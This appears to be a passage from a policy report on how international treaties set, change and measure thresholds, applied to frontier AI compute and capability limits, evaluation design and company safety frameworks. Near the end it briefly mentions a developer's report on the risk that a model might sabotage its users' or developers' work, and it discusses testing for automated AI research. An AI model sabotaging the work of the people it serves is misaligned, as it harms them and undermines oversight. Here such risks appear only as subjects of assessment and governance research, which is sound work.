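That is only slightly faster than the Novichok listing, but the maritime procedure is much harder to obstruct. The Chemical Weapons Convention had 193 member states in 2019, so a one-third rule would have required 65 objections to stop the listing, and Russia's alone would not have delayed it. But Russia would have been free to ignore the new entry, whereas the decision it eventually joined binds all members.

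Under both treaties, a body made up of governments starts the period after which a new rule takes effect. The chemical treaty's technical staff evaluate proposals, and maritime specialists sit in national delegations, but no independent panel can start that period on its own. Giving an expert body that power over AI thresholds would go further than either treaty.

### Atlantic bluefin tuna

The case for giving experts more than an advisory role is strongest where governments have ignored good advice, as they did with bluefin tuna in the eastern Atlantic and the Mediterranean. Member governments set the quotas through the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT). A standing committee of scientists estimates the state of the stock and advises them on catches.

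| Fishing year | Catch the scientists advised (tonnes) | Quota governments adopted (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | About 15,000 | 29,500 |
| 2009 | 8,500 to 15,000 | 22,000 |
| 2010 | 8,500 to 15,000 | 13,500 |

The quota for 2007 was almost twice the advised level. The scientists later estimated the actual catch that year at about 61,000 tonnes, more than double the quota and four times the advised level. A review panel appointed by ICCAT reported in 2008 that ICCAT's management of bluefin was widely regarded as "an international disgrace".

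Governments then changed course quickly. Monaco proposed banning international trade in the fish under CITES, the endangered-species treaty. Its members rejected the ban in March 2010, but the threat of losing their export market had already put pressure on the fishing nations. They adopted a quota within the scientists' range for 2010 and cut it to 12,900 tonnes for 2011. The stock recovered, and quotas later rose well above their old level.

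Letting the scientists set the quota would probably have helped, but the figures for 2007 suggest it would not have been enough. A binding limit of 15,000 tonnes does little to protect the fish if boats land 61,000. ICCAT also had better inspections and catch records by the time the stock recovered, so the recovery was not due to the lower quota alone.

The scientists had the same formal powers in 2010 as in 2006, but the consequences of ignoring them had changed. Advice had also worked under the Montreal Protocol, where companies could sell substitutes for CFCs and the treaty restricted trade with countries that didn't join. Fishing nations had no substitute for bluefin, and each could expect its rivals to catch whatever it gave up.

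Frontier AI looks more like the fishery in this respect. A developer that holds back a model has no equally profitable replacement to sell, and it may expect a competitor to release a similar model anyway. An advisory body for AI would therefore probably need outside pressure to back it, such as a large market that refuses models from developers who ignore the agreed threshold.

In 2022 ICCAT's members agreed in advance on a formula for setting quotas. Scientists feed in measurements of how abundant the fish are, and the formula produces a quota for the next few years. Governments still adopt the result, but they argue about the formula before they know what quota it will produce. An AI agreement could similarly fix in advance how much a threshold should move if outside testers find that smaller models have reached the same capability.

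### Who may change the AI thresholds in Europe and California

The European Commission has a fast procedure for changing the EU's compute threshold. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" unless its developer can show otherwise. The article also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technology makes this necessary. It does so through a delegated act, which can change limited parts of a law without new legislation.

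A delegated act takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, where national ministers sit, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by three months. The Council needs a qualified majority to object, so one country cannot block a new threshold on its own. This is a form of tacit acceptance in which the Commission, rather than a body of experts, makes the change.

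Under *Article 97* of the EU AI Act, either Parliament or the Council can also revoke at any time the Commission's power to change the threshold. That power lasts five years from 1 August 2024, then renews automatically for another five unless one of them opposes this at least three months before the end.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July, left Article 51 unchanged. It rewrote parts of Article 97 to cover other delegated acts, but kept the same term and safeguards for the Commission's power over the threshold.

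The Commission has been slow to use this power. According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), France and Germany were pushing in July 2025 for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. By April 2026, the Commission still had not committed to one, despite concern that the threshold was out of date. It expected to begin enforcement that August, and dozens of models were about to cross the threshold (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

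California has the opposite arrangement, with a firm timetable but very little power. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

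The department must consider, among other things, whether a developer could tell before training a model whether the law would apply to it, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. It then reports to the legislature, which can change a definition only by passing another law. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, so the department must prepare them during 2026, the law's first year in force.

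An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have given officials more authority. A state agency would have reset the compute threshold every year by regulation, with the approval of a new board. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for reasons that went beyond this clause, and legislators left the power out of SB 53.

The European Commission can change the threshold within months but has no deadline for deciding, while California's department has a yearly deadline but no power to make changes. A technical body for frontier AI would do better with both a yearly deadline for a proposal and a rule that the proposal takes effect unless the parties reject it. If the experts found no reason for a change, they could say so publicly, which would at least show that they had considered it.

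### What governments want in return for speed

Governments have good reasons to be wary of binding expert decisions. A parliament that ratifies a treaty approves specific duties. If experts can rewrite those duties later, citizens may be bound by rules that nobody they elected voted for. Technical changes also help some people and hurt others. France and Germany wanted a higher AI threshold to help their own companies, but it would have reduced oversight for people elsewhere in the EU. A state may also worry that a rival country's experts will set the threshold just below the state's own best model.

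Three concessions can make faster procedures easier to accept, but each has a cost.

A veto lets governments stop a change before it binds them. Its effect depends mostly on how many must object. Under the chemical treaty, one state's objection is enough to send a proposal to the conference, but not to defeat it there. Under SOLAS, a change is blocked if more than a third of the parties object, or if parties with half of the world's tonnage do. For AI, a rule that let any one party block changes would be close to useless, since the states with the leading developers would often have a reason to block them. But if those states could never block anything, they would probably not join.

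An opt-out lets one state escape a change while the others go ahead. This works reasonably well when each new participant makes the world a little safer, as with lifeboat rules, but badly when a few parties cause most of the danger. ICCAT's members could exempt themselves from a quota by filing a formal objection, and any member with a large fleet that did so would have undermined the others' restraint. Frontier AI is even more concentrated than fishing. If the United States or China opted out of a lower capability threshold, the change might bind many countries but cover hardly any of the most capable models.

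A sunset clause makes a power or a decision expire after a set time. It seems the least harmful of these concessions for AI, because a government that dislikes a new threshold knows that a mistake won't bind it forever. But an opponent of a useful rule can wait for it to lapse. The EU avoided this for the Commission's power by making renewal automatic unless Parliament or the Council objects. An emergency threshold set by experts is a harder case. Governments would be more likely to accept one that expired unless they confirmed it, but they would then need to be able to meet and vote before it expired.

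An agreement can make a threshold easier to tighten than to loosen. The Montreal Protocol lets any party take stricter measures than the treaty requires, without asking the others. Its 1987 text also made a 50% cut in CFCs automatic unless a two-thirds majority voted to stop it. A frontier AI agreement could likewise let an expert proposal to tighten a threshold take effect by default, and require a positive vote to loosen one. Developers would object that an overcautious threshold could then become hard to remove. That objection would be reasonable, particularly where the threshold is a crude proxy such as compute. Setting a fixed date to review each tightened threshold would partly address it.

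## Writing a definition that everyone measures the same way

Governments that have settled who may change a threshold must still agree on how to measure models against it. Suppose a law covers AI models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer of a new model counts only the main training run and reports 6 × 10^24. An inspector also counts the computation used to generate artificial training text, to train the model further by trial and error, and to train a second model that the developer merged into the first. The inspector's total is 1.05 × 10^25. Both did the arithmetic correctly, but the law covers the model only under the inspector's count.

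A complete definition has seven parts:

- the quantity that the parties want to limit
- the unit in which they express it
- a counting rule, which settles what to include and what to leave out
- a method for obtaining the figure
- the error that an honest measurement may contain
- the person or body that measures, and anyone entitled to check
- the consequence of a result close to the threshold

Negotiators seldom forget the quantity and the unit. They often leave the rest for later, and that is where disputes start.

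### Ozone-depleting potential

Ozone-depleting potentials let the parties to the Montreal Protocol set a single limit for several chemicals that do different amounts of damage. Each potential is the amount of ozone that a kilogram of the chemical destroys, divided by the amount that a kilogram of CFC-11 destroys. CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, therefore has a potential of 1, while Halon-1301, a gas used to put out fires, has a potential of 10.

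Each country adds up its weighted tonnes separately for each group of chemicals. An invented country that used three CFCs would get this total:

| Chemical | Tonnes | Score | Weighted tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| CFC-113 | 500 | 0.8 | 400 |
| CFC-115 | 200 | 0.6 | 120 |
| Total | 1,700 | | 1,520 |

The limit applies to the weighted total, so the country could replace 400 tonnes of CFC-11 with 500 tonnes of CFC-113. It could not use more halon by cutting CFCs, because halons are a separate group with their own limit.

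Scientists' estimates of these ratios change as their models of the atmosphere improve. But the treaty's annexes list one ratio for each chemical, so a country cannot escape a limit by citing a newer study. Every party uses the listed ratio until the parties adjust it, as they did for methyl bromide.

The early CFC limits were also helpfully set as percentages of each country's own use in 1986. If the official score for a country's only CFC was a third too high, its 1986 and current figures would both be a third too high, and the percentage would still be right. A compute threshold is an absolute number, so a similar measurement error would not cancel out.

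The counting rule is just as specific. According to the Ozone Secretariat, "production" excludes recycled material and any amount that a country destroys with an approved technology or uses up entirely in making other chemicals. "Consumption" is production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 2,000 tonnes, turns 300 into other chemicals and destroys 100 has produced 1,600 tonnes. If it also imports 50 and exports 400, it has consumed 1,250, even if none of that has been used yet.

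A country's consumption includes chemicals in storage cylinders but not those inside manufactured products, so importing refrigerators full of CFCs doesn't add to it. The gas already counted toward the consumption of the country that filled the refrigerators, and customs officers would struggle to measure it in every appliance.

### Screening criteria for persistent pollutants

The Stockholm Convention restricts persistent organic pollutants, which are chemicals that break down slowly, travel far and build up in living things. A country that wants to add a chemical to the convention must submit evidence on four criteria, set out in its *Information Requirements and Screening Criteria*.

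| Criterion | Numerical test | Other evidence that can suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Half-life above two months in water, or above six months in soil or sediment | The chemical is otherwise persistent enough to justify consideration |
| Bioaccumulation | Concentration factor above 5,000 in aquatic species or, without such data, log Kow above 5 | High accumulation in other species, high toxicity, or monitoring of living things |
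| Long-range transport | Half-life in air above two days, if the chemical travels mainly by air and the case rests on its properties or a model | Measurements far from the source |
| Harm | None | Evidence of harm, or toxicity data that indicate potential harm |

A half-life is the time it takes for half of the chemical to break down. The concentration factor is the chemical's concentration in an animal divided by its concentration in the surrounding water. At a factor of 5,000, fish in water with one microgram of the chemical per litre would carry about five milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Kow measures how much more readily a chemical dissolves in octanol than in water. Octanol is an oily alcohol that stands in for body fat. A chemical with a log Kow of 5 dissolves 100,000 times more readily in octanol than in water.

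A chemical must meet all four criteria, but it can meet most of them in more than one way. A committee of 31 experts nominated by governments examines each proposal. Under Article 8 of the convention, the committee applies the criteria flexibly and considers all the evidence together.

Suppose a pesticide has a half-life of three weeks in water and eight months in soil. It meets the persistence criterion, because one long half-life is enough. Its measured concentration factor is 3,000, which is too low. Its log Kow of 6 doesn't count, because that test is only for chemicals without a measured factor. The sponsor would need other evidence, such as high levels in seals or birds. Without it, the committee could set the proposal aside, and the sponsor could try again later.

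Something similar happened with PFOS, a chemical in stain repellents and firefighting foam. Its measured factors in fish were below 5,000. But PFOS binds to proteins rather than fat, so the usual tests suit it poorly, and researchers had found high levels in predators such as polar bears. The committee accepted that evidence at the screening stage. Two more stages followed, a study of the risk and another of possible controls, before the parties listed PFOS in 2009.

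This flexibility means a manufacturer can't be sure from the numbers alone that a chemical will stay off the list. It also makes some criteria hard to apply without a committee. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) built a screening tool for pesticide regulators that covers only persistence and bioaccumulation. The FAO's *Pesticide Registration Toolkit* explains that the criteria for transport and harm are "to some extent subjective", so regulators must assess those themselves.

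### The dispute over 150 kilotons

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The quantity and the unit were clear, but the two governments spent years arguing about whether Soviet tests had exceeded the limit, because they had no agreed way to measure an explosion on the other side's territory.

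American analysts relied on earthquake instruments. An underground explosion sends out P waves, fast pressure waves that travel through the Earth's interior. Distant stations record their strength, from which seismologists calculate a magnitude, m. They then convert the magnitude into a yield in kilotons, Y, with a formula fitted to explosions of known size. One later formula for the main Soviet test site, at Shagan River in Kazakhstan, was:

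m = 4.48 + 0.79 log Y

A 150-kiloton explosion there would have a magnitude of about 6.2.

In the 1970s the Americans knew the yields of their own tests, most of them in Nevada, but not those of Soviet tests. The rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of a P wave's energy than the rock under eastern Kazakhstan, so an explosion of the same size looks bigger in Kazakhstan. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, a small error in magnitude becomes a large error in yield. If the difference was 0.3 of a magnitude unit and analysts ignored it, the formula above would overstate the yield of every test in Kazakhstan by a factor of 2.4, and a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like an illegal one of 360.

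Under the treaty's original protocol, the two sides were to exchange geological data and the yields of some past tests, which would have allowed seismologists to correct the formula. But the exchange depended on ratification, and the US Senate had not consented to the treaty. Opponents said the treaty was hard to verify, though ratifying it would have released the data that made it easier to verify.

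In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a likely violation. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* made the critics' case. It objected to the Carter administration's 1977 decision to correct for geology, calling any such correction "at best an educated guess". It also pointed out that explosions at the same site share the same distortion, so analysts can compare them accurately. It argued that the pattern at Shagan River strongly suggested cheating.

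Comparing two explosions can show that one was twice as large as the other, but that alone doesn't prove a violation. To show that the larger one exceeded 150 kilotons, an analyst also needs the true yield of at least one of them, which the Americans lacked.

Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, attributed both the inflated yield estimates and the incorrect claims of cheating to the failure to account for geology. *Lies that stopped a test ban*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, claimed that officials knew the accusations were false when they first made them. The physical evidence favours the Soviet side. Seismologists who used surface waves, a separate kind of signal, found that the seven largest Soviet tests between 1976 and 1982 were nearly identical in size and close to 150 kilotons, as one would expect from a country testing right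 up to the limit.

Random error added to the problem. One estimate put the uncertainty at a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton test would usually appear to be somewhere between 75 and 300 kilotons. A 300-kiloton test had a one-in-40 chance of looking legal, and two such tests had a one-in-1,600 chance of both looking legal if the errors were independent. Repeated measurement therefore helps with random error, but it can't correct a formula that is wrong for the whole site, because every measurement repeats the mistake.

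The negotiators agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches of the threshold each year would not count as a violation, though either side could ask for consultations about them. But they did not say how large a "slight" breach could be, and the allowance is of little use if the two sides can't agree on the yield.

The United States and the Soviet Union finally worked on the method for measuring yield in 1988, when each let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. Technicians placed a cable in a hole near the bomb. As the shock wave spread, it crushed the cable, and instruments tracked how quickly the cable shortened. A bigger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so the technicians could estimate the yield without having to account for rock thousands of kilometres away. Seismologists could also check their formulas against an explosion of known yield.

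A new protocol in 1990 gave each side the right to make such measurements for tests planned above 50 kilotons. It also gave each side access to seismic stations in the other's country and set up a joint commission to deal with questions. The treaty entered into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed. By then the Soviet Union had already conducted its last test, so no one ever had to use the new procedure to settle an accusation against it.

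*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), an Office of Technology Assessment report for the US Congress, describes verification as political as well as technical, because someone must decide how much risk is acceptable and which breaches matter. Better instruments would not have settled those questions, but an agreed method at least keeps them separate from the measurement.

### What counts as training compute

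Compute thresholds have the same gaps, even though compute looks like the easiest AI threshold to define. Proposals for international agreements have set thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, according to Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Researchers also disagree about whether to count computation after the main training run, or even computation used to run the model for users. Two treaties with the same threshold could therefore cover different models.

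The European Commission (2025) gave the most detailed public answer so far in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Its general rule for the 10^25 threshold is that developers should count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. Here is how the rule applies to the invented model from the start of this section, with two further items added:

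| Computation | FLOP | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 6 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | 2 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Training a second model, later merged in | 1 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Failed experiments | 2 × 10^24 | No, if only the staff learned from them |
| Training a larger "parent" model | 3 × 10^25 | No |

The total under the EU rules is 1.05 × 10^25, just over the threshold. Counting every row would give 4.25 × 10^25, about four times as much.

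Synthetic data is training material that an AI model produces. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. Synthetic data that anyone can download is exempt because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public material. As written, the exemption would let the hypothetical developer lower its total to 8.5 × 10^24 by publishing its synthetic data, though this would also give the data to its competitors.

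In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. Updating the model counts, but training a separate model to give the scores does not. The annex has no separate entry for the attempts, but the general rule appears to include them because they contribute to the model's capabilities.

The biggest exemption is for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger parent. The small model can inherit much of the parent's ability, but its developer does not count the parent's training toward the threshold. There is a reasonable argument for this, since otherwise every small descendant of a large model would cross the threshold. But a developer could keep the parent in-house and sell only the small model, and the AI Office would then have to rely on the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold.

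The rules for counting compute depend on who does the fine-tuning, which is further training to adapt a finished model. When the original developer fine-tunes a model, the compute counts toward the same model. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, another company becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For an original trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^24 FLOP, though the company may not know the original figure. The rule is simple, but it can miss changes that matter. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes institutions that quickly changed what a model could do by fine-tuning it with far less than a third of the original compute.

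The EU also has a lower threshold, an indicative 10^23 FLOP, for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. It was still in place in July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). For this threshold, developers count only computation that directly updates the model, so they may have to calculate two different totals for one model.

### How developers estimate the figure

The EU guidelines give developers two main ways to estimate training compute. One, which works for many language models, is to multiply the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by six. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Training one with 600 million parameters, less than a sixth of the size, on 36 trillion tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 1.7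 times as much.

The other way is to start from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H each chip's maximum speed, and U the utilisation, or the share of that maximum the developer achieves. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Utilisation is harder to check, because it depends on the software and on how often the chips wait for data.

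The European Commission allows an error of 30% of the reported estimate. Suppose a developer uses 10^25 FLOP, which is the threshold, at 50% utilisation but assumes 35%. It will report 7 × 10^24, and the error is too large because the allowed range reaches only 9.1 × 10^24. A report of 8 × 10^24 for the same model would be within the margin, and the annex has no rule for an estimate whose range straddles the threshold. A model reported at anything above about 7.7 × 10^24 could therefore have crossed the threshold.

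One simple solution would be to require a better measurement from any developer whose estimate falls between 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25. Another would be to apply the threshold to the top of the estimate's error range. Developers would then have a reason to measure more accurately, since a smaller error would let them train slightly larger models before the extra duties began.

### A stricter definition in a draft treaty

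In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would stop the development of AI far more capable than people. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards such AI as a threat to human survival. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so their treaty limits compute instead.

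Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for those above 10^22. Its definitions differ from the EU's in several ways.

| Question | EU guidelines | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What do the parties count? | All computation that contributes to a model | The computation in a training run |
| How do number formats count? | Every operation counts equally | The raw total or its 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher |
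| What about later training? | It adds to the model's total | It has its own limit of 10^23 FLOP |
| Do failed runs count? | Not if only people learned from them | Each run must obey the limits, whatever its result |
| What error may an estimate contain? | 30% | None stated |
| Who measures? | The developer | A government reports an estimate, the code and the data; American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run |
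| What happens above the limit? | Extra duties, unless the developer shows they should not apply | A ban, and a presumption that the developer sought superintelligence |

The draft and EU definitions differ less over number formats than they appear to. Computers can store numbers with more or fewer bits, and chips work faster with fewer. For 8-bit training, both definitions give the same result because the raw total is the higher figure. For 32-bit training, the draft's figure would be twice the EU's if one 32-bit operation counts as two 16-bit ones. The draft's definition of FLOP does not give the conversion, so a technical annex would need to.

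A more serious gap is that the draft limits each training run but has no rule for whether successive runs on one model are added together. A developer could train a model in 100 stages of 9 × 10^21 FLOP, each too small to need approval, and reach 9 × 10^23. The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a similar problem in their 1976 companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, which limited each explosion to 150 kilotons and a group of explosions to a combined 1,500. The draft could close its gap by adopting the EU's cumulative count.

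The draft also has no explicit rule for synthetic data or merged models. But it would restrict approved runs to a list of permitted techniques, including those for generating data, so inspectors could refuse a method that the counting rule doesn't cover.

Scher and colleagues define chips as a group if they are in the same place, have a fast enough connection, or work together over a network. They say a group needs monitoring if its capacity exceeds that of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Three eight-H100 servers in the same building count as one group. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would exceed this threshold by accident.

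The limit on chips supports the limit on training. The draft rates an H100 at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 16 of them can perform:

16 × 989 × 10^12 = 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second

Dividing 10^22 by that speed gives about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. Reaching 10^24 takes 100 times as long. However, no developer keeps its chips at maximum speed throughout, and halving utilisation doubles the time.

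| Number format and utilisation | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 100% | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 16-bit, 50% | 14.6 days | 4 years |
| 8-bit, 50% | 7.3 days | 2 years |

Scher and colleagues also arrive at 7.3 days and two years, but they assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation. An H100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast, which exactly offsets the time lost to 50% utilisation. An inspector who assumed 16-bit numbers at 50% utilisation would expect an unmonitored group of chips to need two weeks to reach the lower threshold, and might check too late.

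### The case for vague wording

Some vagueness makes agreement possible. Sixteen companies from competing countries could sign the Seoul pledge partly because none of them had to accept another's definition of "severe". If the negotiators had insisted on defining it by a number of deaths, there might have been no pledge.

Vague terms are also harder to game, since a developer that knows the exact counting rule can move its work into an exempt category. Precise lists become outdated. The European Commission declined to write an exhaustive list of what counts as training compute because the methods vary widely and change quickly. Scher and colleagues kept their definition of AI broad because a treaty that covered only today's methods would encourage researchers to find others, though they admit the definition may be too broad.

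These are good reasons to keep a treaty's purpose broad, but much weaker reasons to leave its measurements vague. Parties that sign a vague term only postpone their argument over it until a particular company or country stands to lose, when compromise is harder. A vague term is also easy to game if the party it binds gets to interpret it, as each developer does under the Seoul pledge.

Scher and colleagues argue that numerical limits prevent disputes over the meaning of words, and they cite the 150-kiloton limit as a precedent. That treaty supports only part of their argument. Nobody disputed what 150 kilotons meant, but American officials and their critics could still reach opposite conclusions about whether the same explosions had exceeded it. Because the limit was a number, they were disputing the size of the explosions, and measurements from a cable in a borehole could help settle that.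 Those measurements could not have settled the dispute in the same way if the treaty had banned "excessively large" tests.

The Stockholm criteria suggest that a technical body for AI could combine an exact counting rule for known training methods with an open clause for new ones that add to a model's capabilities. To use the open clause, the body would have to give evidence and publish its reasons. A developer that invented a cheaper training method could not then leave it out of the count merely because it wasn't on the list, and other developers would learn how to count the same method.

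## Testing whether an AI model has crossed a capability threshold

Developers can count compute, but a capability threshold such as "gives substantial help to a novice making a biological weapon" contains no number, so testers have to create one. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a similar threshold for AI that can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons with catastrophic potential.

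Turning that wording into a test takes seven choices.

| Step | What testers must choose | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | Who is trying to do what, and with what resources? | One person with a biology degree and $50,000 tries to produce a known pathogen |
| Tasks | What can volunteers safely do instead? | Five stages of laboratory work on a harmless microbe |
| Comparison group | Help compared with what? | 100 volunteers use the model and 100 use only a search engine |
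| Elicitation | How hard do testers work to get the model's best performance? | They remove its refusals and allow ten attempts at each question |
| Score | Which number sums up the result? | The difference between the groups in the share who finish |
| Cut-off | Which score counts as "substantial"? | 20 percentage points |
| Safety margin | How much earlier should the duty begin? | 5 points, so it begins at 15 |

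The choice of tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a novice must complete all five stages and has a 50% chance at each. If the stages are independent, the novice has about a 3% chance of finishing. A model that raises the chance at each stage to 70% raises the chance of finishing to about 17%. Testers who looked at only one stage would see a gain of 20 percentage points, even though the novice had become more than five times as likely to finish.

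Testers need to specify the date of the AI tools available to the comparison group. Anthropic has a separate threshold for new kinds of weapon, based on whether a model can replace a specialist whom a team would "otherwise" have to recruit. A footnote gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what the team would otherwise have. If testers instead compared each new model with the previous one, models could become much more helpful over several releases without any single release adding enough help to cross the threshold.

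Elicitation matters because dangerous users can try more than once. A model that solves a problem in 20% of attempts has about an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as generating several answers and keeping the best, but it judged the risk of having seriously underestimated capabilities to be low.

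Chance also affects the measured gain. If 20 of 100 volunteers finish the task with a search engine and 35 of another 100 finish it with the model, the gain is 15 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 27. The true effect could be trivial or well above the cut-off.

Nobody has a good method for choosing the size of the safety buffer between current models and dangerous ones. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for a sixfold buffer. The company dropped the figure a year later because the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough" to determine how large the buffer should be.

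### False alarms and misses

The test can raise a false alarm, which triggers a duty for a harmless model, or miss a dangerous one. Suppose the trial has a standard error of six points, roughly what 100 volunteers per group would give. Suppose also that one model truly adds 20 points and another adds only 5.

| Duty begins at a measured gain of | Chance of missing the 20-point model | Chance of a false alarm for the 5-point model |
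|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 5% | 20% |
| 15 points | 20% | 5% |
| 20 points | 50% | Under 1% |

Without a safety margin, the test misses the dangerous model half the time. Lowering the line catches it more often but also flags more harmless models. A larger trial can reduce both errors. With 400 volunteers in each group, the standard error halves, and a line at 15 points would miss the dangerous model 5% of the time and almost never flag the harmless one.

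Where the line belongs depends on what each mistake costs. Call the cost of a false alarm F, the cost of a miss M, and the probability that the model is dangerous, given the test result, p. Imposing the duty is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when:

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a dangerous capability is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the duty should begin once there is a 1% chance of danger. If the two are equally harmful, it should begin at 50%. The harm from a false alarm depends on the duty. A few weeks of unnecessary testing do much less harm than needlessly cancelling a release, so one capability may need a low cut-off for extra tests and a higher one for a ban.

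A developer that picks its own cut-off has a reason to set it too high, because false alarms mostly hurt the developer while misses mostly hurt the public. Experts can estimate the error rates, but the political body should decide how much weight to give a miss relative to a false alarm.

### How the line for automated AI research moved

Developers also watch for models that can do AI research, because such models could speed up the development of their successors and leave less time to prepare for every other danger. This capability is harder to test than the ability to help someone make a weapon, because there is no comparison group. Testers can't compare Anthropic, for example, with a company that has the same staff and chips but no AI tools.

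Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and has reworded it four times since. The quotations come from Anthropic's summaries, except for July 2026, where they come from the policy itself.

| Date | Key words | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | "significantly advance AI development" | First threshold for AI research |
| March 2025 | "fully automate entry-level AI research work" | Two levels; the higher one was "dramatic acceleration" |
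| February 2026 | "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | A number and a baseline |
| April 2026 | "the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities" | Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough |
| July 2026 | "the fastest rate of extended progress" | The pace must also be double the best earlier pace |

Anthropic made the April revision in response to readers who pointed out that "doubling" could refer to either progress or productivity. In its example of progress, compute and the efficiency of training methods each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

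In July, the question was how to treat AI tools that only offset a slowdown. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its best earlier pace without the tools, but stays level with them. AI has then doubled the pace from what it would have been, but Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend might continue unchanged. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and it concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

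These are plausible reasons, and two of the revisions made the term more exact. But the July text also describes a much more capable system than the 2025 text did. A model that doesn't double the rate of progress now meets the threshold only if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost. In the 2025 text, it only had to be able to do entry-level work. GovAI, a research institute, gives the February rewrite as a whole qualified support in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It would rather see a company be honest about its constraints than retain commitments it won't follow.

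OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, dropping the "low" and "medium" risk levels and keeping "High" and "Critical", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the changes were meant to give a sharper focus on the most important risks and "clearer operational guidance". The framework's Critical threshold for self-improvement is the fivefold speed-up over 2024 described earlier.

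Experts were divided over OpenAI's update, according to Fortune (2025). Some praised OpenAI for publishing it at all, but the new text also allowed for cases in which a rival had already released a similarly dangerous model. A later critique, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, points out that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. It also objects that OpenAI never gave a criterion for a "superhuman research-scientist".

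A model that tripled the pace of AI progress could cross Anthropic's threshold but fall short of OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's threshold became less exact when the company dropped its "2x" figure, so nobody outside the company could say whether the model had crossed it.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own line

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level research threshold, which it replaced two weeks later. It said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". As a precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' or developers' work. It had promised such a report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

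By November the company was close to the new threshold as well. It stated in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The same week, METR published two outside assessments based on confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

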